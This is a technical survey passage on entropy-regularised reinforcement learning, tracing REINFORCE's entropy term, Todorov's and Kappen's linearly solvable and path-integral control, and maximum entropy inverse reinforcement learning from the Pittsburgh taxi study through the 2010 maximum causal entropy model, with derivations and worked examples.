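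REINFORCE's weakness is that it explores only through the randomness of its units, which decreases as they learn. Williams points out that one of the simplest algorithms in the family, with two actions, always ends up repeating one action forever, and there is always some chance that it is the worse one. His experiments with Peng showed that REINFORCE tends to converge to local optima. One of the variants they tried to address this, REINFORCE/MENT, includes what their abstract calls "an entropy maximization strategy".

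The effect of an entropy term on the learning rule takes one line to work out. Differentiating $H(\pi_\theta)=-\sum_y\pi_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ gives $-\sum_y\nabla\pi_\theta\,\log\pi_\theta-\sum_y\nabla\pi_\theta$, and the last sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. Hence

$$\nabla\big(\mathbb{E}[r(y)]+\tau H(\pi_\theta)\big)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(y)-\tau\log\pi_\theta(y)\big)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\Big].$$

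The rule is unchanged except that $r-\tau\log\pi_\theta$ replaces $r$, which gives an improbable guess a bonus. Williams's summary likewise places the entropy term "in the reinforcement signal". The bonus is also the mean private shock in the bus model, although here the designer adds it. Replacing $\log\pi_\theta$ with $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ turns the bonus into the per-token KL penalty of language-model fine-tuning.

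For a single unit that emits 1 with probability $p$ and earns $r_1$ or $r_0$, the gradient with respect to the log-odds of $p$ is

$$p(1-p)\Big[(r_1-r_0)-\tau\log\frac{p}{1-p}\Big].$$

At $\tau=0$ the bracket never changes sign, so the unit drifts towards certainty. With $\tau>0$ the bracket is zero at the softmax probability and changes sign beyond it, which moves the unit back.

The reported results are modest. According to the abstract, several algorithms matched the best of Ackley's on a number of the tasks, and REINFORCE/MENT did "especially well on more hierarchically organized tasks". Williams adds that the entropy term helped "certain network architectures" on tasks where some hierarchical organisation helps the search. Williams and Peng's 1989 conference paper on the same functions, *Reinforcement Learning Algorithms As Function Optimizers*, does not mention entropy in its abstract.

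A small example suggests why the architecture might matter. Suppose the strings 00 and 11 earn 1, while 01 and 10 earn nothing. Two independent units cannot produce both good strings without also producing the bad ones, so at $\tau=0.1$ they do best by settling on one good string, for a regularised value of $1.000$. If the second unit's output can depend on the first's, the network can produce both good strings equally often and avoid the bad ones. It then gains entropy without losing reward, and the value rises to $1.069$.

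### What the 1991 paper did not contain

Later authors trace entropy regularisation in sequential problems back to this work. *Improving Policy Gradient by Exploring Under-appreciated Rewards* (2016), for example, credits Williams and Peng with adding the entropy term to escape local optima, and writes the objective for whole sequences of actions. In the 1991 tasks, however, each guess earned its reward at once and had no effect on the next, so the tasks are instances of the single decision with which the theory begins. Neither the abstract nor Williams's summary mentions a value function, soft or otherwise, and there was no next state whose value could be estimated. The episodic version of REINFORCE in the 1992 paper handles one reward at the end of a fixed number of steps, but it credits every step equally and estimates no values.

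There are two ways to extend the 1991 rule to problems with several steps. The first is to add the entropy gradient in each state the agent visits and leave the value function unchanged, which is what "entropy bonus" means from here on. The second is to treat $-\tau\log\pi$ as part of the reward, so that an action gets credit for the entropy available after it. Only the second leads to soft values. In the earlier example of two doors, soft values favour the door with two equally good actions behind it by $2^\gamma$ to 1 at low temperature, whereas an entropy bonus leaves the odds close to even. Rust's 1987 paper on bus engines already contained the recursion that carries this credit backwards.

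## Control with a Kullback-Leibler cost, 2005 to 2009

The log-sum-exp makes the soft Bellman equation nonlinear, so solving it normally takes many iterations. Between 2005 and 2009, the physicist Hilbert Kappen and the control theorist Emanuel Todorov identified a class of problems in which exponentiating the value function makes the equation linear. Control engineers minimise costs instead of maximising rewards, so $v$ here is the lowest expected total cost from a state, called the cost-to-go. It equals minus the soft value $V$.

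### Choosing the next state directly

In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, Todorov (2006) replaces the fixed list of actions with direct control over transition probabilities. Without control, the system moves from state $i$ to state $j$ with probability $p_{ij}$. The controller can replace these passive probabilities with any distribution $u(\cdot\mid i)$ over next states that gives no probability to moves the passive chain never makes. The cost in each state is $q(i)\ge 0$ plus the KL divergence of $u(\cdot\mid i)$ from the passive distribution. The process ends at a goal state, and there is no discounting. The passive chain serves as the reference policy, with $\tau=1$.

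Todorov describes the KL term as an expected price. Before each move, the controller sets a price $\log(u(j\mid i)/p_{ij})$ for every possible next state, then pays the price of the state that occurs. The price is positive for states the controller has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely.

The Bellman equation for this problem is

$$v(i)=q(i)+\min_u\Big\{\sum_j u(j\mid i)\Big[\log\frac{u(j\mid i)}{p_{ij}}+v(j)\Big]\Big\}.$$

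The minimisation is the single decision with a KL penalty solved earlier, with the passive probabilities as the reference and $-v(j)$ as the worth of each next state. The optimum is therefore the tilted distribution

$$u^*(j\mid i)=\frac{p_{ij}\,e^{-v(j)}}{\sum_k p_{ik}\,e^{-v(k)}},$$

and the Bellman equation reduces to $v(i)=q(i)-\log\sum_j p_{ij}e^{-v(j)}$. Now define the desirability of a state as $z(i)=e^{-v(i)}$ and exponentiate both sides:

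$$z(i)=e^{-q(i)}\sum_j p_{ij}\,z(j),\qquad\text{or}\qquad z=GPz,$$

where $P$ is the matrix of passive probabilities and $G$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $e^{-q(i)}$. Goal states have $z=1$. The minimum and the logarithm have both gone, and the unknowns enter linearly.

Suppose there is one state besides the goal, with a cost of 1 per step, and the passive chain moves from it to the goal with probability one half. Then $z=e^{-1}(\tfrac12+\tfrac12 z)$, which gives $z=0.225$ and a cost-to-go of $-\log z=1.49$. The optimally controlled chain moves to the goal with probability $1/(1+z)=0.816$ at each step. It takes $1.225$ steps on average, and its expected control cost is $0.264$. By comparison, the expected total cost is 2 without control and $1+\log 2=1.69$ if the chain is forced to the goal in one step.

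With more states, the controller's problem is a single system of linear equations, whereas policy iteration, a standard method for ordinary MDPs, solves a new system each time it improves the policy. Starting from $z=1$ everywhere and repeatedly multiplying by $GP$ also converges to the solution. In the example this gives $0.368$, $0.252$, $0.230$ and $0.226$, with the error multiplied by $0.184$ at each step.

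Linearity also lets a controller reuse solutions. Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, shows that if two problems differ only in their final costs, adding their desirability functions $z$ solves a third. For example, suppose a building has two exits, and the controller solves one problem for each, with that exit as the goal and an infinite final cost at the other. The sum of the two functions is the exact solution for reaching either exit.

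### Learning from the uncontrolled system

Substituting the linear equation into itself again and again gives a formula for $z$ with no control in it:

$$z(i)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{passive}}\Big[\exp\Big(-\sum_t q(s_t)\Big)\,\Big|\,s_0=i\Big].$$

In the example, the passive chain takes $k$ steps to reach the goal with probability $2^{-k}$, so $z=\sum_k(2e)^{-k}=0.225$, as before. One can therefore estimate the optimal value from runs of the system without a controller. Under optimal control, the probability of each path from state $i$ is its passive probability times $e^{-\text{cost}}$, divided by $z(i)$. The desirability $z(i)$ of the starting state is thus the partition function of this distribution over whole paths.

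Todorov turned the linear equation into a learning rule called Z-learning. After seeing the passive chain move from $i$ to $j$ at a state cost $q$, the learner updates its estimate by

$$\hat z(i)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,\hat z(i)+\alpha\,e^{-q}\,\hat z(j),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. Q-learning, the standard way to learn optimal values by trial and error, stores a number for every pair of state and action and needs a minimum over actions at each update. Z-learning stores one number per state and takes no minimum.

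To compare Z-learning and Q-learning fairly, Todorov built pairs of grid worlds with identical optimal values. In the version for Q-learning, one action in each state reproduced the optimal transition probabilities, and the others permuted them. Both learners followed the same random policy, each with its own tuned step size. They converged equally fast in the small grid, but Z-learning was clearly faster in the larger one. Z-learning also outperformed Q-learning in Todorov's 2009 comparison, which let the learners act on their current estimates. Unlike Q-learning, however, Z-learning must know the passive probabilities to act this way, both to compute $u^*$ and to correct for no longer sampling from the passive chain. The grids were also built to belong to the linear class, so the results measure the advantage of exploiting a structure known to be there.

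### Shortest paths and ordinary MDPs

Two other experiments in 2006 used linear problems to approximate ordinary ones. For shortest paths in a graph, Todorov took a random walk as the passive chain and charged $\rho$ for each step outside the goal. If the shortest path from $i$ has $s$ edges and no node has more than $d$ neighbours, then

$$\rho s\;\le\;v(i)\;\le\;\rho s+s\log d.$$

The lower bound holds because every path takes at least $s$ steps, and the upper bound is the cost of forcing the walk along the shortest path. Dividing the bounds by $\rho$ and letting $\rho$ grow gives $s$. On a grid with obstacles, $\rho=50$ gave every shortest-path length exactly after rounding down. But $\rho$ cannot grow indefinitely, because $z$ is at most $e^{-\rho s}$ and a computer eventually rounds $z$ to zero.

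Todorov presented this as a reduction of shortest paths to an eigenvalue problem, since $z$ is an eigenvector of $GP$ with eigenvalue 1. He wrote that the running time on sparse graphs is proportional to the number of nodes $n$, compared with $n\log n$ for Dijkstra's algorithm. This comparison is too favourable to his method, because breadth-first search already runs in linear time when all edges have the same length. Each multiplication by $GP$ also carries information about the goal only one edge further, so a graph with long paths needs many multiplications. In 2009 the method recovered all the path lengths in a graph of 190,914 internet routers about five times faster than a dynamic programming method, but Todorov acknowledged that it still needed a thorough comparison with dedicated algorithms.

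The embedding of ordinary MDPs is more ambitious. Suppose action $a$ in state $i$ has cost $\ell(i,a)$ and leads to next states with distribution $\tilde p(\cdot\mid i,a)$. The method looks for a state cost $q(i)$ and passive probabilities $p_i$ that satisfy

$$q(i)+\mathrm{KL}\big(\tilde p(\cdot\mid i,a)\,\|\,p_i\big)=\ell(i,a)\quad\text{for every action }a.$$

These equations are linear in $q(i)$ and the logarithms of the passive probabilities. They have a solution if, for instance, the actions' distributions are linearly independent and all allow the same next states. The resulting linear problem includes every original action at its original cost, along with many new distributions, so its cost-to-go cannot be higher than that of the original problem.

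Todorov tested the embedding in a grid world with random costs between 1 and 10, where each action moved to the intended neighbour with probability $0.8$. The optimal values of the two problems had an $R^2$ of $0.986$, which shows that they are closely correlated but doesn't directly measure the quality of the resulting decisions. A 2009 test measured both, using a machine that wears out over 50 time steps and can receive ten levels of repair. The values had an $R^2$ of $0.993$, and the policy from the embedding performed $0.9$ per cent worse than the optimum, while a random policy performed 64 per cent worse. Todorov had no theoretical bound on the error.

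### Path-integral control in continuous time

Kappen (2005), in *Linear Theory for Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, had already obtained a linear equation for systems that move continuously under random disturbance. The state $x$ follows

$$dx=\big(b(x,t)+a\big)\,dt+d\xi,$$

where $b$ is the system's own drift, $a$ is the controller's push and $\xi$ is Gaussian noise with covariance $\nu$ per unit of time. The controller pays $\tfrac12a^{\mathsf T}Ra$ for pushing, a running cost $q(x,t)$, and a final cost $\phi$ that depends on where the system ends up. The cost-to-go $J$ satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, the continuous-time form of the Bellman equation. The best push is $-R^{-1}\nabla J$, and substituting it leaves a term quadratic in $\nabla J$.

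Now write $J=-\tau\log\psi$, so that $\psi$ plays the part of $z$. The second derivatives of the logarithm produce another quadratic term with the opposite sign, and the two cancel if $\nu=\tau R^{-1}$. The equation for $\psi$ is then linear, with the solution

$$\psi(x,t)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{uncontrolled}}\Big[\exp\Big(-\frac1\tau\Big(\phi(x_{\text{end}})+\int q\,dt\Big)\Big)\Big].$$

One estimates it by simulating many trajectories without control and averaging $e^{-\text{cost}/\tau}$ over them. The same simulations also give the best control at the current time, which is the average of the trajectories' first random displacements per unit of time, with each trajectory weighted by its $e^{-\text{cost}/\tau}$. Physicists call this kind of average over all trajectories a path integral, so the method is called path-integral control.

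The sampling can be very inefficient. In Kappen's test, a particle had to pass through one of two slits in a wall and finish near the centre line. Most uncontrolled trajectories hit the wall, and even with 100,000 trajectories for each starting point, the estimated cost-to-go was off by up to about 6. Steering the samples along the best noise-free routes, and reweighting them to correct for the steering, cut the largest error to about $0.1$ with 100 trajectories. *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*, Kappen's longer paper of the same year, explains that he could write down those routes by hand in this one-dimensional example. Harder problems need a numerical method to find them.

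Noise can also change the best plan qualitatively. With narrow slits at $x=1$ and $x=-1$ and a time $T$ left before the wall, the optimal push in one dimension is

$$a=\frac1T\Big(\tanh\frac{x}{\nu T}-x\Big).$$

When the particle is near the centre line, this control pushes it back towards the line if $T>1/\nu$ and away from it if $T<1/\nu$. Choosing a slit while the wall is far off would waste effort, because the noise may carry the particle to the other one. Without noise, the controller would choose immediately.

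Dividing continuous time into short steps of length $h$ connects the two theories. Each push then shifts a Gaussian distribution over the next state, and under Kappen's condition $\tau$ times the KL divergence between the shifted and unshifted Gaussians is exactly $\tfrac h2a^{\mathsf T}Ra$, the cost of the push. Todorov used this link to solve a standard problem in which a car must drive over a hill and park. His method matched the performance of ordinary dynamic programming with about 10 times fewer updates than policy iteration and 100 times fewer than value iteration. He explains in the supplement that these ratios leave out the time the older methods spend on minimisation.

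Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*, report that the two lines of work began independently but drew on the same earlier results. The logarithmic change of variables goes back to Schrödinger, and Wendell Fleming had brought it into control theory in the 1970s, but they say nobody used it to solve control problems for over 30 years. The change of variables would not have made Rust's bus model linear, because that model has random mileage and discounting. Kappen's version led to practical methods in robotics. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) describes PI², which improves robot policies by sampling, and model predictive path integral control, which plans over a moving time window. *Path integral control in the complex plane* (2026) cites recent applications to open quantum systems and quantum chemistry.

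### The price of linearity

Dvijotham and Todorov describe the main restriction as interchangeability, meaning that anything the controller can bring about must also be possible by chance, and vice versa. In Kappen's version, the condition $\nu=\tau R^{-1}$ penalises control heavily in directions with little noise and rules it out in directions with none. It also excludes disturbances that the controller cannot counter directly, such as wind that rocks a train sideways when the driver can only speed up or slow down.

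In a discrete MDP, the controller must be free to choose any distribution over the possible next states. Ordinary actions in a random environment do not give it that freedom. A robot whose every move slips with probability $0.2$ cannot choose to slip less often, whereas Todorov's controller can, for a price. To see where linearity fails, take the soft Bellman equation with a KL penalty on actions, leave out discounting and exponentiate it:

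$$e^{V(s)/\tau}=\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\tau}\exp\Big(\frac1\tau\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]\Big).$$

The last factor is a geometric mean of the next states' desirabilities $e^{V(s')/\tau}$, but a linear equation would need their arithmetic mean. The two means are equal for all values of the next states only if each action has a single possible outcome. If transitions are deterministic and different actions lead to different states, choosing an action is the same as choosing the next state, and the soft Bellman equation is linear in $e^{V/\tau}$. Text generation meets this condition, since adding a token to a text has only one possible result.

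*Efficient Implementation of Reinforcement Learning over Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) relies on the deterministic case. Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate with data without decrypting it, but comparisons are much harder on encrypted data than additions and multiplications, so it helps not to have to compute a minimum.

Discounting breaks linearity even when the controller can choose the next state freely, because $e^{-\gamma v}=z^\gamma$. The equations for the usual objectives are as follows, with powers taken element by element:

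| Objective | Equation | Linear in $z$? |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost until a goal | $z=GPz$ | Yes |
| Total cost over a fixed number of steps | $z_t=G_tP_tz_{t+1}$ | Yes |
| Average cost $c$ per step | $e^{-c}z=GPz$ | Yes, with $c$ found from the largest eigenvalue |
| Discounted cost | $z=GPz^\gamma$ | No |

Todorov found that repeated substitution still converges quickly in the discounted case, but other uses depend on exact linearity. For example, *Ground States of Quantum Many Body Lattice Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats the Schrödinger equation as a linearly solvable decision problem, and discounting would break the correspondence.

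How much the restriction on transitions matters depends on the task. Piray and Daw (2021), in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, propose the linear equation as a model of planning in the brain. The model achieved nearly optimal average costs in decision trees seven levels deep, with deterministic moves and random costs. For random transitions, they first solve the problem as if the agent could choose the next state, then pick the action probabilities that come closest to producing the desired transitions. This method reproduced the pattern of human and animal choices in a well-known two-step task, where each first action leads to its usual destination 70 per cent of the time. It failed in a task where one state leads to $+10$ or $-10$ with equal probability whatever the agent does. When $\tau=1$, the linear equation gives that gamble a value of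 about $9.3$ instead of 0, so the agent chooses it over a better alternative.

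## Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, 2008

Todorov and Kappen computed behaviour from a known cost. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does the reverse. An observer who knows the states, actions and transitions of an MDP watches an agent act in it and tries to infer the reward. Rust had done this for Harold Zurcher's engine replacements. Computer scientists had a different motive. They wanted to program machines by demonstration, because people who drive well can't write down a reward function for good driving but can easily show someone how to drive.

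### Many rewards, many policies

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the agent behaves optimally and described the set of all rewards that would make its policy optimal. This set is large and always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. They proposed, as a heuristic, choosing a reward that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from the alternatives.

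Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to imitate an agent without knowing which reward is the right one. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, $r(s)=\theta\cdot f(s)$. In driving, the features might record the current lane and whether the car has just hit another. The expected return of a policy is then $\theta\cdot\mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[\sum_t\gamma^tf(s_t)]$ is the policy's expected total of each feature. Write $\mu_E$ for the demonstrator's totals. If the learner's totals are within $\epsilon$ of these, then for any weights of length at most 1,

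$$|\theta\cdot\mu(\pi)-\theta\cdot\mu_E|\;\le\;\|\theta\|\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\|\;\le\;\epsilon.$$

So a learner that matches the demonstrator's features earns almost the same return on the demonstrator's own reward, whatever that reward is. To find such a learner, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm repeatedly finds the reward weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin, then adds the optimal policy for those weights. The learner can match the features by drawing one of these policies at random at the start of each run. Given two minutes of demonstration in a driving simulator, the algorithm reproduced five driving styles, including one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible.

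Different behaviours can match the same feature totals. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) imagine a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both totals by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip except one, and driving in circles on that one.

The same freedom exists in much smaller problems. Suppose three routes to work include 0, 5 and 10 miles of interstate, and a driver averages 7 miles. Route probabilities of $0.3$, $0$ and $0.7$ give this average, and so do $0$, $0.6$ and $0.4$. But the first set rules out the middle route and the second rules out the route with no interstate, and the average doesn't justify either exclusion.

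### The path distribution of greatest entropy

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose among the matching distributions by a rule from statistical physics, the principle of maximum entropy: take the most spread-out distribution that satisfies the constraints. They apply it to whole paths. Let $f_\zeta$ be the total of each feature along a path $\zeta$, and let $\tilde f$ be the average total in the demonstrations. When transitions are deterministic, the problem is

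$$\max_P\;H(P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)f_\zeta=\tilde f,\quad\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)=1.$$

Give the feature constraints a vector of multipliers $\theta$. What remains is the single decision solved earlier, with $\tau=1$, paths in place of actions and $\theta\cdot f_\zeta$ as the worth of each path. The solution is again a softmax:

$$P(\zeta)=\frac{\exp(\theta\cdot f_\zeta)}{Z(\theta)},\qquad Z(\theta)=\sum_{\zeta'}\exp(\theta\cdot f_{\zeta'}).$$

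The multipliers act as reward weights, $Z$ is the partition function, and paths with equal reward have equal probability. In the example, the three paths have probabilities $0.154$, $0.292$ and $0.554$, and the reward weight is $0.128$ per interstate mile.

One finds $\theta$ by maximum likelihood. The average log-probability of the demonstrated paths is $L(\theta)=\theta\cdot\tilde f-\log Z(\theta)$. Differentiating $\log Z$ gives the expected features under the model, so

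$$\nabla L(\theta)=\tilde f-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)f_\zeta.$$

The gradient of $L$ is the observed feature count minus the expected one. If the model predicts fewer interstate miles than were observed, gradient ascent raises the weight on interstate miles. At the maximum the counts match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee holds. $\log Z$ is convex because it is a log-sum-exp of linear functions, so $L$ is concave and gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a lower local maximum.

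The maximum entropy distribution is unique, but more than one set of weights can produce it. For example, every route between two given places has the same net change in height, so any weight on that feature fits the data equally well. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch later characterised all the rewards that lead to a given entropy-regularised policy.

### Backward and forward passes

The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so nobody can compute the expected features by listing them. Ziebart and colleagues use dynamic programming instead. The backward pass computes, for each state $s$, the sum $Z(s)$ of $e^{\text{reward}}$ over all paths from $s$ to the destination. It sets $Z=1$ at the destination and $0$ elsewhere, then repeatedly applies

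$$Z(s)=\sum_a e^{r(s,a)}\,Z(s'_a)$$

to the other states, where $s'_a$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. After $N$ rounds, $Z(s)$ includes every path of at most $N$ steps. Taking logarithms and writing $V=\log Z$ turns the recursion into the soft Bellman equation with $\tau=\gamma=1$. The agreement is exact because the log-probability of a path is the sum of the log-probabilities of its actions when transitions are deterministic. The entropy of the path distribution is therefore the expected sum of the entropies of the choices along the way, which is what soft values count.

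The probability of an action is its share of the sum, $\pi(a\mid s)=e^{r(s,a)}Z(s'_a)/Z(s)$. The forward pass starts with probability 1 at the origin and spreads it step by step according to these action probabilities. Each state's expected number of visits is the total probability that reaches it over all steps. Multiplying each state's features by its expected visits and summing over states gives the expected feature counts. The algorithm then changes the weights in the direction of the gradient and runs both passes again.

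The sum over paths can diverge even when every step has a negative reward. Suppose one action leads to the destination and two others lead back to the same state, each with reward $-c$. There are $2^k$ paths with $k$ loops, each with weight $e^{-c(k+1)}$, so $Z$ is finite only if $c>\log2$. When $c$ is below $\log2$, the entropy gained from another loop exceeds the reward lost. Ziebart and colleagues note that the sum cannot diverge for weights fitted to trips that reached their destination.

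The 2008 algorithm only approximates the theory. When path length is limited, the correct action probabilities depend on how many steps remain, but the algorithm uses the same probabilities at every step. In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) derived an exact version and compared the two on 5,808 taxi trips in Porto. The exact version did better than a rule that always takes the shortest path, and the 2008 algorithm did far worse than that rule. The 2008 paper also used a further approximation for random transitions. In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) replaced it with a theory designed for such transitions.

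### Three paths from A to B

The main rival to Ziebart and colleagues' model in 2008 was an action-based model, which applies the softmax to ordinary optimal values, $\pi(a\mid s)\propto e^{Q^*(s,a)}$. Its agent chooses noisily now but assumes that it will act optimally afterwards. Ziebart and colleagues compare the two models on a small road map. From A, a driver can take path 3 straight to B or a road to a junction C, where paths 1 and 2 split. All three paths have the same reward, which we can set to zero.

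In the maximum entropy model, the backward pass gives $Z(B)=1$, $Z(C)=2$ and $Z(A)=3$. The driver goes to C with probability $2/3$ and chooses between the two paths there with equal probability, so each of the three paths has probability $1/3$. In the action-based model, both actions at A have $Q^*=0$, so the driver goes to C with probability $1/2$. Each path through C then has probability $1/4$, and the other path has probability $1/2$. The action-based model's probabilities also depend on the direction of travel. If all three paths meet at B, a driver going back to A makes a single three-way choice, and the model gives each path probability $1/3$.

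Researchers working on conditional random fields, models for labelling sequences such as sentences, call this effect label bias. The action-based model divides probability only among the alternatives at each junction, so paths that pass through many junctions end up with less. The best path therefore need not be the most probable. If path 1 is better than the other two by $0.4$, the action-based model still gives path 3 the highest probability.

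Entropy and KL regularisation also disagree here, because A and C offer two actions each but path 3 avoids the choice at C. With an entropy reward, $V(C)=\log2$ and $V(A)=\log3$, which reproduces the equal thirds. With a KL penalty against a reference that chooses uniformly at each junction, $V(C)=\log(\tfrac12+\tfrac12)=0$ and $V(A)=0$, so the driver heads for C half the time. That gives the 25, 25 and 50 per cent of the action-based model. The two models part company once the rewards differ:

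| Model | Path 1 (reward 0.4) | Path 2 (reward 0) | Path 3 (reward 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy over paths | 0.427 | 0.286 | 0.286 |
| KL to a locally uniform reference | 0.332 | 0.223 | 0.445 |
| Softmax of $Q^*$ | 0.358 | 0.240 | 0.401 |

As in Todorov's problem, the KL version multiplies each path's weight by the path's probability under the reference, which is $\tfrac14$ for paths 1 and 2 and $\tfrac12$ for path 3. The entropy and KL versions agree only if this probability is the same for every path.

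The choice of model therefore affects the inferred reward. Suppose real drivers split 50, 25 and 25. An analyst using the action-based model or the KL version concludes that all three paths are equally good. The maximum entropy model fits this split by giving the shared road to C a weight of $-\log2=-0.693$, and an analyst who trusts it concludes that drivers dislike that road.

Ziebart and colleagues regard equal probability for equal rewards as correct, but that depends on whether the paths are real alternatives. If paths 1 and 2 differ only in which side of a block they pass, a driver may well see only two routes from A to B and choose evenly between them. An even split over three paths would then be wrong. Maximum entropy spreads probability over a list of possibilities, so subdividing the list arbitrarily changes its predictions.

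### The Pittsburgh taxi study

Ziebart and colleagues tested their model on GPS data from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving over 12 weeks. They matched the data to a road network of over 300,000 segments and 900,000 transitions between segments, divided the traces into about 13,000 trips, and discarded roughly 30 per cent as too short, too noisy or too circular. They trained on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested on the other 7,403. Each model was given the start and destination and had to predict the route.

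The reward had 22 features, which counted miles by road type, speed and number of lanes, and turns by type. All trips shared one set of weights, so preferences learned from one trip applied to the others. The team summed over a fixed class of reasonably good paths, rather than all possible paths, to save time and limit loops. This restriction may explain why the model did well in Pittsburgh while the published algorithm failed in Porto.

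Ziebart and colleagues compared their maximum entropy model with the action-based model, a fastest-route rule and maximum margin planning. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich proposed maximum margin planning in 2006. It looks for a reward under which the demonstrated route beats every alternative by a margin, and it struggles when drivers are inconsistent because there may be no such reward.

| Model | Average distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
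|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based, most probable path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, lowest-cost path | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The gains in route matching are statistically significant but small. Maximum entropy matched 1.49 percentage points more of the distance than the action-based model, and 3.5 points more than maximum margin planning. Part of the first gap comes from label bias during prediction, since keeping the action-based weights but predicting the lowest-cost path recovers 0.44 points. Compared with that stronger version, maximum entropy matched at least 90 per cent of the distance on about 165 more of the 7,403 trips.

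The difference in log probability is larger, and means that the maximum entropy model gave a typical route a probability of about 1 in 940, compared with 1 in 2,700 for the action-based model. It is unclear how well this measures prediction, because Ziebart and colleagues describe the routes as training data in the text but as withheld data in the table caption.

Better features improved matching more than changing the model did. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* uses the same taxi data with a larger training share, and adds the time of day, traffic reports and a separate adjustment for each road segment. With these changes, the maximum entropy model matched 82.6 per cent of the distance. The fastest-route rule scored 72.5 per cent, almost the same as before, so the new test was probably about as hard as the old one.

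*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), a much larger comparison, did not reproduce maximum entropy's advantage over the action-based model. It tested how often each model predicted the exact driving route in multiple metropolitan areas. With linear rewards, maximum entropy was right 45.21 per cent of the time, the action-based model 45.24 per cent and maximum margin planning 42.44 per cent. The action-based model also gave the real routes a higher average log probability, $-3.93$ compared with $-4.44$ for maximum entropy. With neural-network rewards, which of the two probabilistic models did better varied from test to test, but maximum margin planning did worse than both.

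The Google team also showed that the three methods belong to one family. Each member starts from the ordinary optimal values, which a shortest-path algorithm finds with little computation, and applies the log-sum-exp recursion $H$ times. $H=0$ gives maximum margin planning, $H=1$ gives the action-based model, and the result approaches maximum entropy as $H$ grows. Intermediate values of $H$ gave a slightly higher exact-match rate than any of the three, at 45.52 per cent with linear rewards. For live requests, the system stores the learned rewards and looks up the single best route, so it does not need the probabilities.

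### What the probabilities are for

The probabilities matter when the observer has to reason from incomplete evidence. Suppose a driver has gone from A to B and the destination $d$ is unknown. Write $Z_d$ for the sums from a backward pass with $d$ as the destination. The probability of the observed stretch, given $d$, is $e^{\text{reward}}Z_d(B)/Z_d(A)$, and its reward is the same for every $d$. Bayes' rule then gives

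$$P(d\mid A\to B)\;\propto\;P(d)\,\exp\big(V_d(B)-V_d(A)\big).$$

A destination becomes more likely if the driver's progress has raised the soft value for it. If moving to B raises the soft value for one destination by 2 and lowers it for another by 1, the odds of the first against the second rise by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20. Maximum margin planning does not allow this calculation because it assigns no probabilities to paths.

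In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart and colleagues used 1,881 withheld trips to compare the method with Predestination, an earlier system that assumes drivers head efficiently for their goal. With the best variant of each, the method's average error in predicting the destination was 6.70 km after 10 per cent of the trip, compared with 7.74 km for Predestination. Predestination was slightly more accurate after 60 per cent of the trip (4.46 km to 4.70 km) but less accurate after 90 per cent (3.69 km to 3.13 km). When the destination was known and the task was to predict the next turn, the model was right at 93.2 per cent of 55,725 junctions. The best model based on the frequencies of past turns was right at 86.2 per cent, and it had little evidence to use at junctions where the training data held few similar trips.

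## Maximum causal entropy and random transitions, 2010

The Pittsburgh study could treat every transition as deterministic because a driver's turn determines which road comes next. In many other MDPs, an action has several possible outcomes. The 2008 model goes wrong in these MDPs because it spreads probability over whole paths, which depend on chance as well as the agent's choices. In 2010, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey replaced it with a model that maximises the entropy of the choices alone.

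### An agent that chooses its luck

In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues extended their path distribution to random transitions by multiplying each path's weight by the probabilities of the transitions along it. The backward pass becomes

$$Z(s)=\sum_a e^{r(s,a)}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,Z(s').$$

With $V=\log Z$, an action is worth $r(s,a)+\log\mathbb{E}_{s'}[e^{V(s')}]$. In the soft Bellman equation with $\tau=\gamma=1$, it is worth $r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$.

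Suppose a gamble pays 10 or 0 with equal chance and a safe option pays 6. At $\tau=1$, the 2008 recursion assigns the gamble a value of $\log(\tfrac12e^{10}+\tfrac12e^0)=9.31$ and a selection probability of $0.965$. The soft Bellman equation assigns it its average payoff, 5, and a selection probability of $1/(1+e)=0.269$.

The 2008 distribution gives the path that gambles and wins a probability of $0.965$, and the path that gambles and loses a probability of about $0.00004$. No policy can produce this distribution, because half of all gambles lose. In effect, the model lets the agent swap the fair coin for one that always wins, with a penalty of $\log2=0.693$, so the gamble is worth $9.31$ instead of 10. Todorov's controller can actually change the odds in this way, and his equation is linear for the same reason as this model's.

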